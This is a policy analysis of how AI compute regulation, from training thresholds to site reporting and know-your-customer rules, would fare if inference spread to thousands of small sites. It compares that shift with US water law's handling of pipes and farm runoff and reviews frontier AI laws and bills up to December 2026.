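# Regulating AI compute when it spreads from a few giant sites to thousands of small ones

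## AI compute, and why the size of a site matters to a regulator

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. Since 2022 governments have used it to regulate AI. The United States restricted exports of AI chips, and both the United States and the European Union tied legal duties to the amount of compute used to train a model. These measures suited the industry of the early 2020s, when a few companies trained and ran the most capable models in a small number of very large data centres, so regulators could find the sites and knew which companies to contact.

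Running a model, however, takes far less hardware than training one, and a capable model can now run on a machine the size of a filing cabinet. If much of this work moved to thousands of small operators, regulators would face a problem more like farm runoff than a factory pipe, a distinction US water law makes.

### Chips, training and inference

An accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic that AI models need. Most of that arithmetic is multiplications and additions that do not depend on one another, so a chip can perform many at once. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* explains that accelerators outperform ordinary processors at AI work because they specialise in this parallel computation. The best-known kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU), which engineers first developed to render images. The industry now uses Nvidia's H100, a data-centre GPU, as its standard of comparison.

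Training is the computation that produces a model by adjusting its parameters (the numbers that hold what it has learned) over a very large body of data. Inference is the computation that runs the finished model to answer a request or do a task. One training run takes far more computation than one inference, but operators run so many inferences that these take up most of the total. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate by Amazon's cloud business that inference made up 90% of its workload. Inference can also make a model more capable, because an operator can have it reason for longer, or try a problem many times and keep the best answer. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that a capability which would need 10²⁶ operations of training in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10²⁴ in a model that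 uses extra inference in this way. These figures are illustrative, not measured, but they show why a regulator who watches only training could miss capabilities that come from inference.

The size of a training run is the number of FLOP it performs, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Patel and Nishball (2024), in *100,000 H100 Clusters*, estimate that OpenAI trained GPT-4 with about 2.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP, using about 20,000 chips of the generation before the H100 for 90 to 100 days. They calculate that a cluster of 100,000 H100s could do the same training in four days. In 100 days, it could perform about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

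Analysts measure the computing capacity of a site, or of a company's whole stock of hardware, in H100-equivalents. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), which launched the research group Epoch AI's public database of large AI sites, defines one H100-equivalent as the peak performance of one H100. In its *Methodology*, Epoch AI adds up the peak number of 8-bit operations per second for all the chips, then divides by 1.979 × 10¹⁵, the H100's own figure. (An 8-bit number occupies eight binary digits. Shorter numbers are quicker to multiply but less exact.) The formula counts only peak arithmetic, so two sites with the same score may differ a good deal in memory and networking.

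US export rules rate chips individually by total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak operations per second, in trillions, times the bit length of the numbers. In a worked example from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits both give a TPP of 4,800, so handling shorter numbers does not by itself raise a chip's rating. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, which gives it a TPP of 15,832, however many chips are installed alongside it. TPP remains in use, for instance in a January 2026 Bureau rule on chip exports to China.

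### Why regulators chose compute

Sastry and colleagues were the first to make the full case for governing AI through compute, and they credit Tim Hwang with an early version from 2018. Their argument rests on four properties of compute.

Large-scale compute is detectable. An AI supercomputer holds tens of thousands of chips and draws tens of megawatts, in an industrial building whose owner needed permits and a power connection. Compute is also excludable, because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, which nobody can do with a published algorithm or a downloaded model. It is quantifiable, because an inspector can count chips and look up what each can do, whereas a research team's talent cannot be measured this way. A handful of firms also control the supply. At the time of the paper, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using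 lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML produced, and Nvidia designed over 90% of data-centre GPUs.

Several kinds of rule rely on these properties. A compute threshold is an amount of compute above which legal duties begin. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in 2023 and his successor revoked, required US developers to notify the government and share their safety-test results if a training run passed the threshold. A reporting duty requires a company to tell the authorities what computing capacity it holds and where, or how much of it a customer has used. A know-your-customer (KYC) rule requires a compute provider, any firm that rents out computing capacity, to identify its customers and keep or report a record of who they are.

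Legislators and officials designed all of this around training. Ansari compares the EU's AI Act, the US order and the emerging British regime and finds that each sets its threshold by training compute and places no obligation on inference. He argues that KYC has a related weakness, because the checks suit a large, identifiable customer who commits to a long job, while inference arrives as a stream of small requests, many of them generated by software.

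Sastry and colleagues warned that compute governance would work less well on small deployments, especially where anyone can download the model, and they recommended excluding small-scale computing entirely. In their view it was "not feasible to regulate every instance of AI model deployment", nor desirable. The approach was workable because a relatively small number of data centres housed a significant fraction of the compute behind frontier models. That was true of the market in 2024, and the case for site-based rules weakens if it stops being true.

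### Why inference spreads more easily than training

Developers usually train a large model by running many copies of it at once. Each copy adjusts its parameters using its own share of the data, and then all the copies must combine their adjustments into a common version before continuing. Even more data moves within each copy. The model is too big for one chip, so engineers divide each layer among several chips, which exchange intermediate results many times within a single step. The links that are fast enough for this are short and expensive, and they also break. Patel and Nishball calculate that on a new cluster of 100,000 GPUs, the first failure would come after about 26 minutes, even if each network link ran for five years on average before failing. Without special precautions, that failure would interrupt the whole run.

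Engineers have loosened this constraint but not removed it. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) describes methods that cut the traffic between copies by up to a factor of 500. Start-ups have used such methods to train models of about 10 billion parameters on GPUs on different continents, and in one case, INTELLECT-1, the copies synchronised only once every 38 minutes. The resulting models scored below others of similar size. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) proposes to break training into pieces that consumer machines can handle, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls the assumption that frontier training happens in identifiable data centres "increasingly fragile". Training may well spread, but spreading it takes difficult engineering.

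Inference requires hardly any communication between sites. The answer to a user in Leeds doesn't depend on the answer to a user in Lyon, so two sites that each hold a copy of the model can serve them without exchanging messages. An operator who wants to serve twice as many people can open another site, and if one site fails, the other keeps working. If the model is open-weight, meaning its developer has published the parameters, the operator can download a copy.

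Each site needs enough memory for the whole model. Patel and Nishball estimate that training a model of 1.8 trillion parameters, the size they attribute to GPT-4, takes up to 10.8 terabytes for the parameters and the optimiser's running records alone. At 80 gigabytes a chip, that fills 135 H100s. To run the finished model, an operator stores only the parameters, which take 1.8 terabytes at 8 bits each, or 0.9 terabytes at 4 bits with some loss of accuracy. A site with twenty H100s has 1.6 terabytes of memory, so it could run the 4-bit version with room left for the working data, but it could not train the model in the ordinary way.

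Spreading inference across many sites is possible but not necessarily economical. Kryś and colleagues note that running an open-weight model at scale still requires specialised compute, which usually sits in large clusters and costs more than most can afford. *DICOMPUTE* (2026), a design for inference across scattered machines, presents the approach as an addition to big data centres and acknowledges that busy clusters keep strong advantages. It does so even though it comes from a team at a blockchain network that would gain if such systems caught on.

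### One site of 100,000, or 5,000 sites of 20

Putting 100,000 H100-equivalents in one site gives the same total arithmetic capacity as spreading them across 5,000 sites of 20 each. The single site would be large but no longer exceptional. A site of that size was the largest in the world in September 2024, according to Epoch AI, whose figures show the record doubling every seven months since. The largest in late 2026, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has about 1.475 million H100-equivalents by Epoch AI's estimate.

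The power comparison starts with one H100 chip, which draws 700 watts. Patel and Nishball add 575 watts for its share of the rest of the server and about 10% for storage, switches and other equipment, which makes 1.4 kilowatts. For 100,000 chips that comes to 140 megawatts, which they round up to about 150. To add cooling and electrical losses at peak load, Epoch AI multiplies the equipment's power by 1.4. A small site in an office building might need a higher or lower multiplier.

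| | The single site | Each small site |
|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents | 100,000 | 20 |
| Power for computing equipment | 140 megawatts | 28 kilowatts |
| Power including cooling and losses | about 196 megawatts | about 39 kilowatts |
| Households that draw as much as the computing equipment | about 112,000 | about 22 |
| Cost of servers, 2024 prices | over $4 billion | over $800,000 |

The household figures use Kryś and colleagues' rate of 80,000 households per 100 megawatts. The server costs come from scaling down Patel and Nishball's figure for a cluster of 100,000.

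Newer chips need less power and space for the same capacity. Colossus 2 needs about 0.85 kilowatts per H100-equivalent before cooling. At that rate the single site would draw 85 megawatts and each small one 17 kilowatts. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that performance per watt improves 1.34-fold each year, enough to halve the power for a given capacity in under two and a half years. A small site could also fit in much less than a room. The specification for NVIDIA's *DGX B200*, a server with eight newer chips, lists a maximum draw of 14.3 kilowatts and a case 44 centimetres high and 90 deep. That server amounts to about 18 H100-equivalents by Epoch AI's formula.

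Giant sites and small ones differ most in what an outsider can see. Epoch AI finds large AI sites by looking in satellite images for cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, and by reading the permits that owners must file for diesel generators. This method can be very accurate. At a Google building in Omaha, analysts counted seven cooling towers with two fans each, estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, and found almost the same number in a permit. But the method depends on industrial-scale equipment. Epoch AI acknowledges that the many sites below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount of compute, and it estimates that its database covers 46% of the world's AI compute. A 28-kilowatt site is more than three thousand times smaller than a 100-megawatt one, needs no substation of its own, and can be cooled by an ordinary commercial air conditioner.

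The number of owners can differ from the number of sites. The single site has one owner or operator, although someone else may use it. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI as the owner of the older Colossus 1 and Anthropic as its user, and notes that such arrangements are often secret. The 5,000 small sites might belong to 5,000 separate businesses, since a hospital or a mid-sized law firm could afford $800,000, or to one company with a server in each of its branches. A duty based on a company's total compute would cover that one company but none of the 5,000 separate businesses. A duty based on the size of a site would miss the small sites in either case, unless legislators set the threshold at about one modern server, and it would then also cover every firm that had bought one.

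Two of the four properties change little in the move from one site to 5,000. The chips still come from the same few suppliers, and each still has the same TPP. Detection from outside fails almost entirely. Whoever holds a chip can still deny others its use, but an authority that wants to cut off a user may have to reach thousands of holders, and first it has to learn who they are. Thresholds, reporting duties and KYC rules each depend on a different mix of these properties, as do the alternatives that reformers have proposed, so some may work better than others after the move.

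## How water law treats pipes and runoff

The Clean Water Act, which took its present form in 1972, is the main US law on the pollution of rivers, lakes and coastal waters. A factory that discharges waste through a pipe needs a permit, which comes with limits, monitoring and penalties, but a farm whose fertiliser washes into a stream when it rains generally needs no federal permit. The government relies on grants and persuasion to reduce the damage from farm runoff. Regulators have controlled pipes strictly and runoff loosely for decades, and the results help indicate what to expect if AI computing spreads to many small sites.

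### Permits for pipes

Before 1972, the law set standards for rivers, not for the pipes that emptied into them. When a river fell short, officials had to work out who was to blame. The Congressional Research Service's *Clean Water Act*, a summary of the law for Congress, says that by the late 1960s many people thought this approach was flawed, because officials struggled to link a particular discharger to the state of the water and enforcement took too long. The 1972 law made any discharge from a point source, such as a pipe, unlawful unless a permit allowed it. Officials no longer had to prove that a factory had harmed the river, only that it had no permit or had violated the one it had.

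Much therefore depends on what counts as a point source. The definition, reproduced in the Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA's) *Clean Water Act Section 502*, covers "any discernible, confined and discrete conveyance" from which pollutants may flow. Its examples include pipes, ditches, tunnels, wells, containers and ships, as well as concentrated animal feeding operations (livestock farms that confine their animals, subject to size cut-offs). Congress exempted stormwater from farms and the water that drains back from irrigated fields, even though that water may well reach a river through a ditch, so the line between pipe and runoff is partly a political choice.

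EPA's *NPDES Permit Basics* explains how a company gets a discharge permit under the National Pollutant Discharge Elimination System (NPDES). The company applies at least 180 days before it expects to start discharging. It applies to a state agency in most states and to EPA in three. The agency publishes a draft permit and takes public comments. The final permit lasts at most five years, after which the company must renew it.

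The limits in a permit come from two calculations. EPA first works out how clean an industry, such as petroleum refining, can get its waste with good treatment technology, and sets a limit for the whole industry on that basis. The 1972 law gave industries until July 1977 to install the "best practicable" technology, and later deadlines required the stricter "best available" technology that was economically achievable. If the river still fails its standard, the agency can tighten the limits of the plants that discharge into it. A permit usually caps the pollutant and lets the company choose how to meet the cap.

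The company then samples its own discharge, sends the results to regulators and must tell them when it breaks its limits. Inspectors also visit to check. Regulators can respond to violations by issuing orders that carry fines or by going to court, and people who wilfully break the rules and endanger the public can go to prison. EPA calls the public's role "equally important". The monitoring reports are public, and anyone who finds a violation in them can sue the company unless regulators have already acted.

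A permit of this kind can take six months or longer to obtain, which would be a heavy burden if thousands of small businesses each needed one. An agency can instead write one general permit in advance for dischargers that do much the same thing. Each operator joins by filing a short notice with basic information about itself and its discharge, and coverage often begins immediately. EPA's general permit for pesticides covers some operators without any paperwork. The permit system can therefore handle many small sources, provided that each has an identifiable outlet.

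### Grants for runoff

Nonpoint source pollution has no such outlet. EPA's *Polluted Runoff* describes it as pollutants that rain and snowmelt carry over and through the ground into rivers, lakes and groundwater. The 1972 law did little about it beyond general planning. In 1987 Congress added section 319, which set up a grant programme. Each state writes a plan for managing its runoff. If EPA approves the plan, EPA gives the state an annual grant, and the state chooses projects to fund. To receive the next year's grant, the state must satisfy EPA that it has made progress. Grants cover up to 60% of a programme's costs.

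The projects pay for what officials call best management practices, such as fencing cattle out of a stream or planting a strip of grass along the bank to absorb nitrogen and phosphorus before they reach the water. About 40% of section 319 projects deal with agriculture (EPA, 2025). The Department of Agriculture spends far more on farm conservation, but most of that money isn't aimed specifically at polluted rivers. Its main programme received $1.4 billion in 2012 and set aside $33 million of it for water quality in impaired or threatened watersheds.

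EPA can press a state through the state's grant, but it has no direct authority to make a landowner do anything. States may regulate runoff themselves, and a handful do to some extent. Farms in Pennsylvania must have a plan for conserving soil, and dairies in Washington State must have one for managing nutrients. These rules apply to what the farmer does because what leaves the farm is hard to measure. Officials in both states said such rules were limited in scope and that success still depended largely on volunteers.

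### The pollution budget

Permits and grants meet in a calculation called the total maximum daily load, or TMDL, which states must make for waters that fail their standards. The Congressional Research Service's *Clean Water Act and Pollutant Total Maximum Daily Loads (TMDLs)* calls it "essentially a pollution budget". The state estimates the most of a pollutant that the water can take in a day and still meet its standard, then divides that amount up:

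Total maximum daily load = permitted allocations + diffuse allocations + safety margin

The permitted allocations go to point sources. The diffuse allocations cover runoff, pollution that settles from the air and whatever occurs naturally. The safety margin allows for uncertainty about how the pollutant affects the water, and a state can provide it by making cautious assumptions elsewhere in the calculation.

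One nitrogen budget in California allowed point sources to discharge 5.5 pounds a day and nonpoint sources 8.5 pounds, a total of 14 pounds before any separate safety margin. Runoff was bringing in about 84 pounds a day, so it had to fall by 75.5 pounds, or 90%. Even if every permitted discharger had closed, unchanged runoff would have delivered six times the combined allowance.

The two parts of such a budget have very different legal force. A regulator can write the 5.5 pounds into permits and penalise anyone who exceeds them. For the 8.5 pounds, the state has mainly grants and persuasion, and federal law does not require the state to carry out the budget at all. According to the Congressional Research Service, most states lacked the money and data to calculate these budgets, and few budgets appeared until environmental groups sued in more than three dozen states.

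### What the two regimes achieved

The clearest comparison comes from *Clean Water Act* (2013), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal programmes for Congress. The auditors randomly sampled 191 of the nearly 35,000 budgets that EPA had approved by the end of 2007, long enough before the audit for states to have acted on them. They surveyed the state official responsible for each budget and received 177 replies. Among budgets whose status the officials knew, 83% had met their targets for point sources and 20% their targets for nonpoint sources.

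Those rates cover only the budgets whose status was known. The officials did not know whether point sources had met their targets in 36% of cases, or whether nonpoint sources had in 48%. Across all the budgets, they could confirm success in roughly 53% for point sources and 10% for nonpoint sources, which is still a large gap.

The targets were also unequal. GAO cites a 2009 EPA study of 399 point-source allocations, which found that 68% were already consistent with the limits in existing permits. Those allocations required nothing new, whereas the California budget required a 90% cut in runoff. Some of the difference between 83% and 20% therefore reflects how much work was left. Point sources had less left to do partly because permits had been reducing their discharges since the 1970s.

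State officials said the result on runoff was poor simply because little or none of the work had been done. They considered willing landowners helpful for almost all the runoff budgets, but had them for only 36% and had enough money for 14%. They expected 13% of the waters with runoff budgets to meet their standards within five years. EPA had estimated that, at past rates of funding and restoration, cleaning up all the waters impaired by nonpoint pollution would take more than 1,000 years.

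GAO's *Nonpoint Source Water Pollution* (2012), an audit of the section 319 grant programme, found that its projects had helped to restore more than 350 water bodies since 2000, at an average cost to the programme of about $200 million a year. More than 33,000 water bodies were still impaired, mainly by runoff. The auditors surveyed 524 project managers, of whom 57% replied, and estimated that 28% of projects had missed at least one of their original objectives. About half of the difficulties were beyond the staff's control, such as bad weather. Planners could generally have foreseen the rest, such as failing to get access to the land. One state received $285,000 to help homeowners repair leaking septic tanks, but only one homeowner wanted to take part.

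More recent evidence supports this, though less directly. EPA's *National Water Quality Inventory* (2024) reports excessive phosphorus in 42% of US river and stream miles, based on sampling at randomly chosen sites in 2018 and 2019. EPA uses these samples because states' assessment methods differ too much for their results to be combined. Phosphorus comes from sewage works as well as farms, so the figure does not measure the effect of runoff alone. The University of Georgia's *Parts of Clean Water Act not effective in controlling nutrient pollution* describes a study by the university's researchers that found no effect of current policies on statewide nutrient pollution. One of the researchers, Naslund, called for a serious look at the reliance on voluntary measures.

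The Chesapeake Bay is a harder test, because governments there tried much more than usual. After largely voluntary efforts fell short, EPA itself wrote a pollution budget for the whole bay. The states had to identify specific measures, report on progress every two years and have all the measures in place by 2025. Easton, Stephenson and colleagues (2025), in *The nonpoint source challenge*, conclude that the bay still doesn't meet its water quality goals, primarily because of nonpoint pollution. They suspect that too few of the right practices were in use and that planners had overestimated how well those practices work. Nutrients left in the landscape by earlier farming may also be hiding some of the benefit.

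### Why runoff is hard to control

A regulator who samples a lake can measure how much phosphorus is in it but can't tell whose land it came from. Mariposa Lake in Iowa, for example, receives runoff from 580 acres of farmland, and the state set a single phosphorus limit for all of that land without identifying which fields contributed most. If the lake exceeds that limit, no particular farmer has broken a rule. Congress solved this attribution problem for factories in 1972 by moving the test from the water to the discharge pipe, but fields have no equivalent point where a regulator could test the runoff.

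Weather makes the problem worse, because one heavy storm can wash tons of soil off even a careful farmer's field, while a careless farmer may lose little in a calm year. Even a perfect measurement of what left the farm would therefore be weak evidence of how well the farmer had behaved. The delays that Easton and colleagues describe in the Chesapeake make water quality harder still to interpret, since a change this year may result from what people did long ago.

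The number of owners would be a problem even without these uncertainties, because someone has to approach each landowner and each can refuse. Officials may also not know what those who agree have done. The 2008 Farm Bill barred the Department of Agriculture from disclosing certain information about farmers in its conservation programmes, including where their projects are. The figures it could share covered areas averaging 10,000 square miles, while EPA needed data on individual stretches of stream. EPA officials told GAO that this was the biggest single gap in their ability to track progress on runoff.

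Attempts to tighten the rules have also met organised opposition. In 2000 EPA issued a regulation that would have required states to show how they would carry out their budgets, including reasonable assurance that runoff would fall. States objected to the burden, farm groups questioned EPA's authority, and the forestry industry objected to the likely costs to its members. Environmentalists complained that the timetable was too slow. Congress held 13 hearings and barred EPA from spending money to implement the rule for its first two fiscal years. EPA withdrew the rule before it took effect.

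When Congress created the grants in 1987, some members called the voluntary approach a starting point, to be changed if it failed to improve water quality significantly. GAO advised Congress in 2013 to reconsider the approach. Congress had not done so by April 2017, and GAO closed the recommendation as not implemented. GAO's *Puget Sound* (2023) repeated the advice after officials in Washington State said there were limits to what voluntary action could achieve.

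### How far the comparison with compute holds

Small AI sites resemble farms mostly in number and ownership. They could have thousands of owners, each with a small share of the total and a plausible claim to be too minor to regulate. A rule that covers only big sites can miss most of the activity even if every big site complies, as permits alone would have done in California. A regulator who does not know how many small sites exist cannot tell whether a programme aimed at them is working. State officials had this problem with nearly half of their runoff budgets.

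Physically, however, a small AI site is much more like a pipe than a field. It has a known location, an electricity meter and an owner. Its operator can record how much work it does, and unlike runoff, that amount doesn't depend on the rain. An inspector who finds 20 accelerators in a law firm's basement can tell whose they are. The chips also come from one of a few manufacturers, so unlike rain, they could be tracked from the factory onward.

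This removes the problem of attribution, which is the hardest part of controlling runoff, but regulators would still have to find the sites. They could not tell from a meter reading of 28 kilowatts whether a building contains AI servers or a commercial kitchen. Permit systems already try to find many small, discrete sources, however, and the general permit is a closer model for this than the farm grant. An AI regulator could write one set of conditions for all small operators and ask each to file a short notice with its address, owner and number of chips. Whether the notices would be worth the trouble depends on the harm they might help prevent, and here compute differs from pollution in a way that weakens the comparison more seriously.

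Nitrogen above a certain level damages a river whichever farm it came from, so a regulator can add up the pounds from different farms. The harm from compute depends on how it is used. A server that transcribes doctors' notes may perform the same number of operations as one that helps someone break into a bank. A pollution budget also starts from a safe total, and there is no agreed figure for how much inference a country can safely host. To set one, a regulator would first need a theory of how danger grows with the total amount of inference.

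The difference also affects how much partial compliance achieves. If 90% of farms cut their runoff, the river gets most of the benefit, but getting 90% of small AI operators to follow the rules may achieve very little if the danger comes from the few who don't. The water comparison therefore fits best where the worry is about the total, such as the combined effect of a very large number of AI agents, and worst where a single site could do serious damage.

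Motive matters for the same reason. A farmer gains nothing when fertiliser runs off into a stream, but someone who uses AI to commit crimes, or to avoid a rule on a valuable activity, has a reason to hide. Voluntary programmes are especially weak against such people, because an AI operator who volunteers for inspection is probably one the regulator had no need to inspect. A farmer who volunteers at least reduces pollution a little, even if worse polluters stay away. Hidden operators can also move to another country and serve the same users by running a copy of the model there, whereas a field drains into the same river every year.

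The 83% and 20% figures from GAO's survey are not a forecast for large and small AI sites. The group with pipes faced binding permits, while the group with runoff got mostly grants and advice, so the survey cannot separate the effect of the physical difference from the effect of the law. Small AI sites would be a new combination, since they are discrete like pipes but might be left to voluntary rules like farms.

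City stormwater is runoff that ends up in a pipe and needs a permit, so it partly shows how well binding rules work on runoff. In EPA's 2009 study, 21% of the allocations called for permit changes that regulators had not yet made, and all of these involved municipal stormwater or sewers that overflow in heavy rain. This delay, even under binding law, suggests that a good part of runoff's poor record comes from the physical difficulty of controlling it. Small AI sites do not share that difficulty, so binding rules might work better on them than on stormwater, at least for operators who are not trying to hide.

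The political history of water law may apply to AI compute more directly than the percentages do. Sastry and colleagues recommended leaving small-scale computing out of compute governance, which is probably sensible while small sites matter little. But farm runoff kept its exemption long after EPA identified it as a leading cause of the remaining pollution, partly because the people who benefited were numerous and well organised. If thousands of hospitals, law firms and shops own AI servers that no rule covers, they too will have reason to resist regulation, so a legislature that exempts them now should expect the exemption to be hard to remove.

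## The case for regulating only the largest developers and sites

Most AI safety law already exempts small operators, and its supporters think it should. They expect the gravest harms to come from frontier models, the most capable of their time, which only a few companies can afford to train. They argue that supervising those companies closely would deal with most of the danger at little cost, and would let hospitals, start-ups and universities use AI without regulatory paperwork.

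### Why supporters look to the top of the market

*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, by Pistillo and colleagues, starts from the observation that a model's errors fall at a fairly predictable rate as developers add training compute, data and parameters. Its practical abilities improve less smoothly. Early versions of GPT-3 could hardly add or subtract, but accuracy jumped well above chance at about 2 × 10²² FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to scoring, because a test that accepts only fully correct answers hides gradual progress. Pistillo and colleagues reply that all-or-nothing results are often the ones that matter.

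If unexpected abilities tend to appear first in the largest models, regulators will learn most by examining those. Everyone else can also use what they find to prepare before cheaper models acquire the same abilities.

A compute threshold makes the relevant companies easy to identify. A developer can estimate the compute for a training run before starting it, so it knows whether the law will apply, and an inspector can check the figure afterwards. The cost of training keeps small firms below the threshold. On Patel and Nishball's figures, a cluster of 100,000 H100s, with servers worth over $4 billion, needs about 17 days to perform 10²⁶ FLOP, while a site with twenty H100s would need more than 220 years.

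Politicians of both parties have favored this approach. Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican sponsor of one of the bills in Congress, said that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way" (Ripon Advance, 2026, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*). Anthropic, which such laws would cover, also proposes exempting start-ups and very small companies, based on their revenue or research spending, in its *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework*. California legislators narrowed their bill, SB 53, to meet objections. According to a California Assembly analysis, they raised the revenue threshold for a "large" developer from $100 million to $500 million and excluded models below the compute threshold.

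Supporters also argue that this approach can work when inference spreads to small sites. If the law requires a developer to test a model before distributing it, then 5,000 small operators who download it will all be running a tested model. This fails if the developer was outside the law's jurisdiction or below its threshold, or if an operator retrains the model to remove its safeguards.

### What the laws count

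The training thresholds that Ansari surveyed do not count inference for users, but a developer's total can still include a good deal of inference done while building a model. One model may write practice material for another, or a model may attempt the same problem many times while software rewards its good attempts, a method called reinforcement learning. The EU's AI Act counts the compute used to generate such practice material, as Pistillo and colleagues point out. The definition in SB 53, which Counsel Stack reproduces, includes reinforcement learning and fine-tuning (further training of an existing model).

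New York's RAISE Act uses the same 10²⁶ threshold as SB 53, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Both laws bind only developers. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* contrasts them with SB 1047, an earlier California bill that would also have put duties on compute providers and auditors. The governor vetoed it in 2024.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals before Congress in early December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in force.

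| Rule and its status in December 2026 | What triggers a duty | Who reports what | Whether inference counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: in force | Training a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP | The developer notifies the European Commission, assesses the model's risks and reports serious incidents | Only before deployment, for example to generate training data |
| California SB 53: in force | Training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations; further duties above $500 million in revenue | The developer reports safety incidents to the state, on deadlines that vary with severity | Only as part of training |
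| New York RAISE Act: enacted | Training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations; further duties for large developers | The developer reports safety incidents within 72 hours | Running a model triggers no duty |
| Executive Order 14110, model test: revoked | Training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | The developer told the government about the training and shared safety-test results | No |
| Executive Order 14110, site test: revoked | Holding a site that can perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second | The holder reported the site's existence, location and capacity | No; the test measured capacity for training |
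| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text: proposed, since revised | Training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations; further duties by revenue and spending | The developer reports safety incidents; large developers also report catastrophic risks, including from internal use | Only as part of training |
| MONITOR Act: introduced 3 December 2026 | Releasing an advanced model | The developer seeks government approval, and independent organisations check the model | The duty arises before release |
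| SAFE AI Act: discussion draft | Deploying a frontier model, inside the company or outside | The developer reports incidents and admits government evaluators | Testing covers models for internal use |

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has the most detailed scale of duties. Every developer above 10²⁶ operations would have to publish information about its models and report incidents, as the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace* explains. A developer that has also earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years counts as "large" and would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and pay for a yearly independent audit. One that has earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion counts as "very large" and would need continuing assessment by a licensed verifier. *FRONTIER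 Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, gives a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation per day.

A developer enters each of the upper tiers only if it meets both the spending and revenue tests. A laboratory that had spent $12 billion but earned $3 billion would avoid the strictest duties, although its models might be as dangerous as those of a rival with higher revenue. Revenue is a much better measure of whether a company can afford to comply than of the risk its models pose.

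The SAFE AI Act would go further into the developer's own operations. Its sponsors' November 2026 outline included safety frameworks and emergency powers over models that pose an immediate danger (Office of Representative Sara Jacobs, 2026, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*). The later draft would also let the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities, or limit the "inputs" to developing them. Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research. AI agents do such research by running finished models, so the limits could restrict a developer's inference even though inference doesn't count toward any threshold. Most of the bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

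### The site test, whole and divided

Executive Order 14110 also had a test for sites, which applied to machines in a single data centre, joined by network links faster than 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second for training AI. At the rate Patel and Nishball expect from H100s, a site exactly at that limit could perform 10²⁶ FLOP, the order's threshold for models, in about 33 days. Officials would therefore have known where someone could train a covered model, even if the developer had not reported it.

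A site with 100,000 H100s crosses the line comfortably if the calculation uses 8-bit numbers:

100,000 × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ = 1.98 × 10²⁰ operations per second

With 16-bit numbers, each chip performs half as many operations and the site reaches 0.99 × 10²⁰, just under the threshold. The order did not specify a number length. The phrase "theoretical maximum" favours the 8-bit figure, but the owner of a site this size could have argued for the 16-bit one.

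If the owner divides the chips equally between two data centres, each has a capacity of 0.99 × 10²⁰ even at 8 bits, and neither has to report. If the owner instead puts 20 chips at each of 5,000 sites, each site's capacity is about 4 × 10¹⁶, roughly 1/2,500 of the threshold. The combined capacity is still 1.98 × 10²⁰, but the order did not add separate data centres together, even when one company owned them all.

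For training, exempting the 5,000 small sites makes sense, because a developer would struggle to train a frontier model across them. Exempting two sites of 50,000 makes less sense, because training across them would be easier. In his 2024 essay *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, the policy analyst Dean Ball observed that large companies already wanted to pool distant data centres for a single training run, partly because few places could supply enough power for the whole run. Dividing the hardware would not have changed the developer's duty under the model threshold, which counted all operations wherever they took place, but it would have removed the reports that helped officials check compliance.

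The site test is a poor measure of inference at sites below the reporting threshold. Officials would have received one report about the single large site and none about the 5,000 small ones, although both could serve about the same number of users.

A fixed site threshold also covers smaller buildings as chips improve. Reaching the threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second takes about 50,500 H100s, whose servers draw some 64 megawatts, or about 2,800 of Nvidia's newer DGX B200 servers, which draw about 40 megawatts. Colossus 2 has about 29 times the threshold capacity. If the government revived the test with the same number, it would cover sites much smaller than the giant ones, but a server in a law firm's basement would still fall far below the threshold.

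### Whether training compute still indicates danger

The more basic objection is that training compute no longer tracks the risks regulators care about. According to Ansari, Hooker argued in 2024 that the relationship between training compute and risk is not stable, and that more compute does not always mean more risk. She also objected that thresholds ignore the ways people find to get more out of a model after training. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Cravath, adds that a model's architecture and training method can greatly change how many operations its training takes.

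Ball argued that this creates a dilemma for anyone setting a threshold. As compute gets cheaper, a fixed threshold covers more and more small companies. If regulators raise it to spare them, capable models can fall below it, because developers learn to get the same ability from less compute. Ball noted that eighteen months after GPT-4's release, models with 8 billion parameters, less than a two-hundredth of its size, matched it on important tests.

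On the second trend, research cited by Pistillo and colleagues found that better algorithms for language models have had the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. If that continued, a developer could match a 10²⁶-FLOP model with 10²⁵ FLOP after about two and a half years, and the new model would fall well below the thresholds in SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Patel and Nishball estimate that GPT-4 took 2.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, which would put it above the European threshold and below the American ones.

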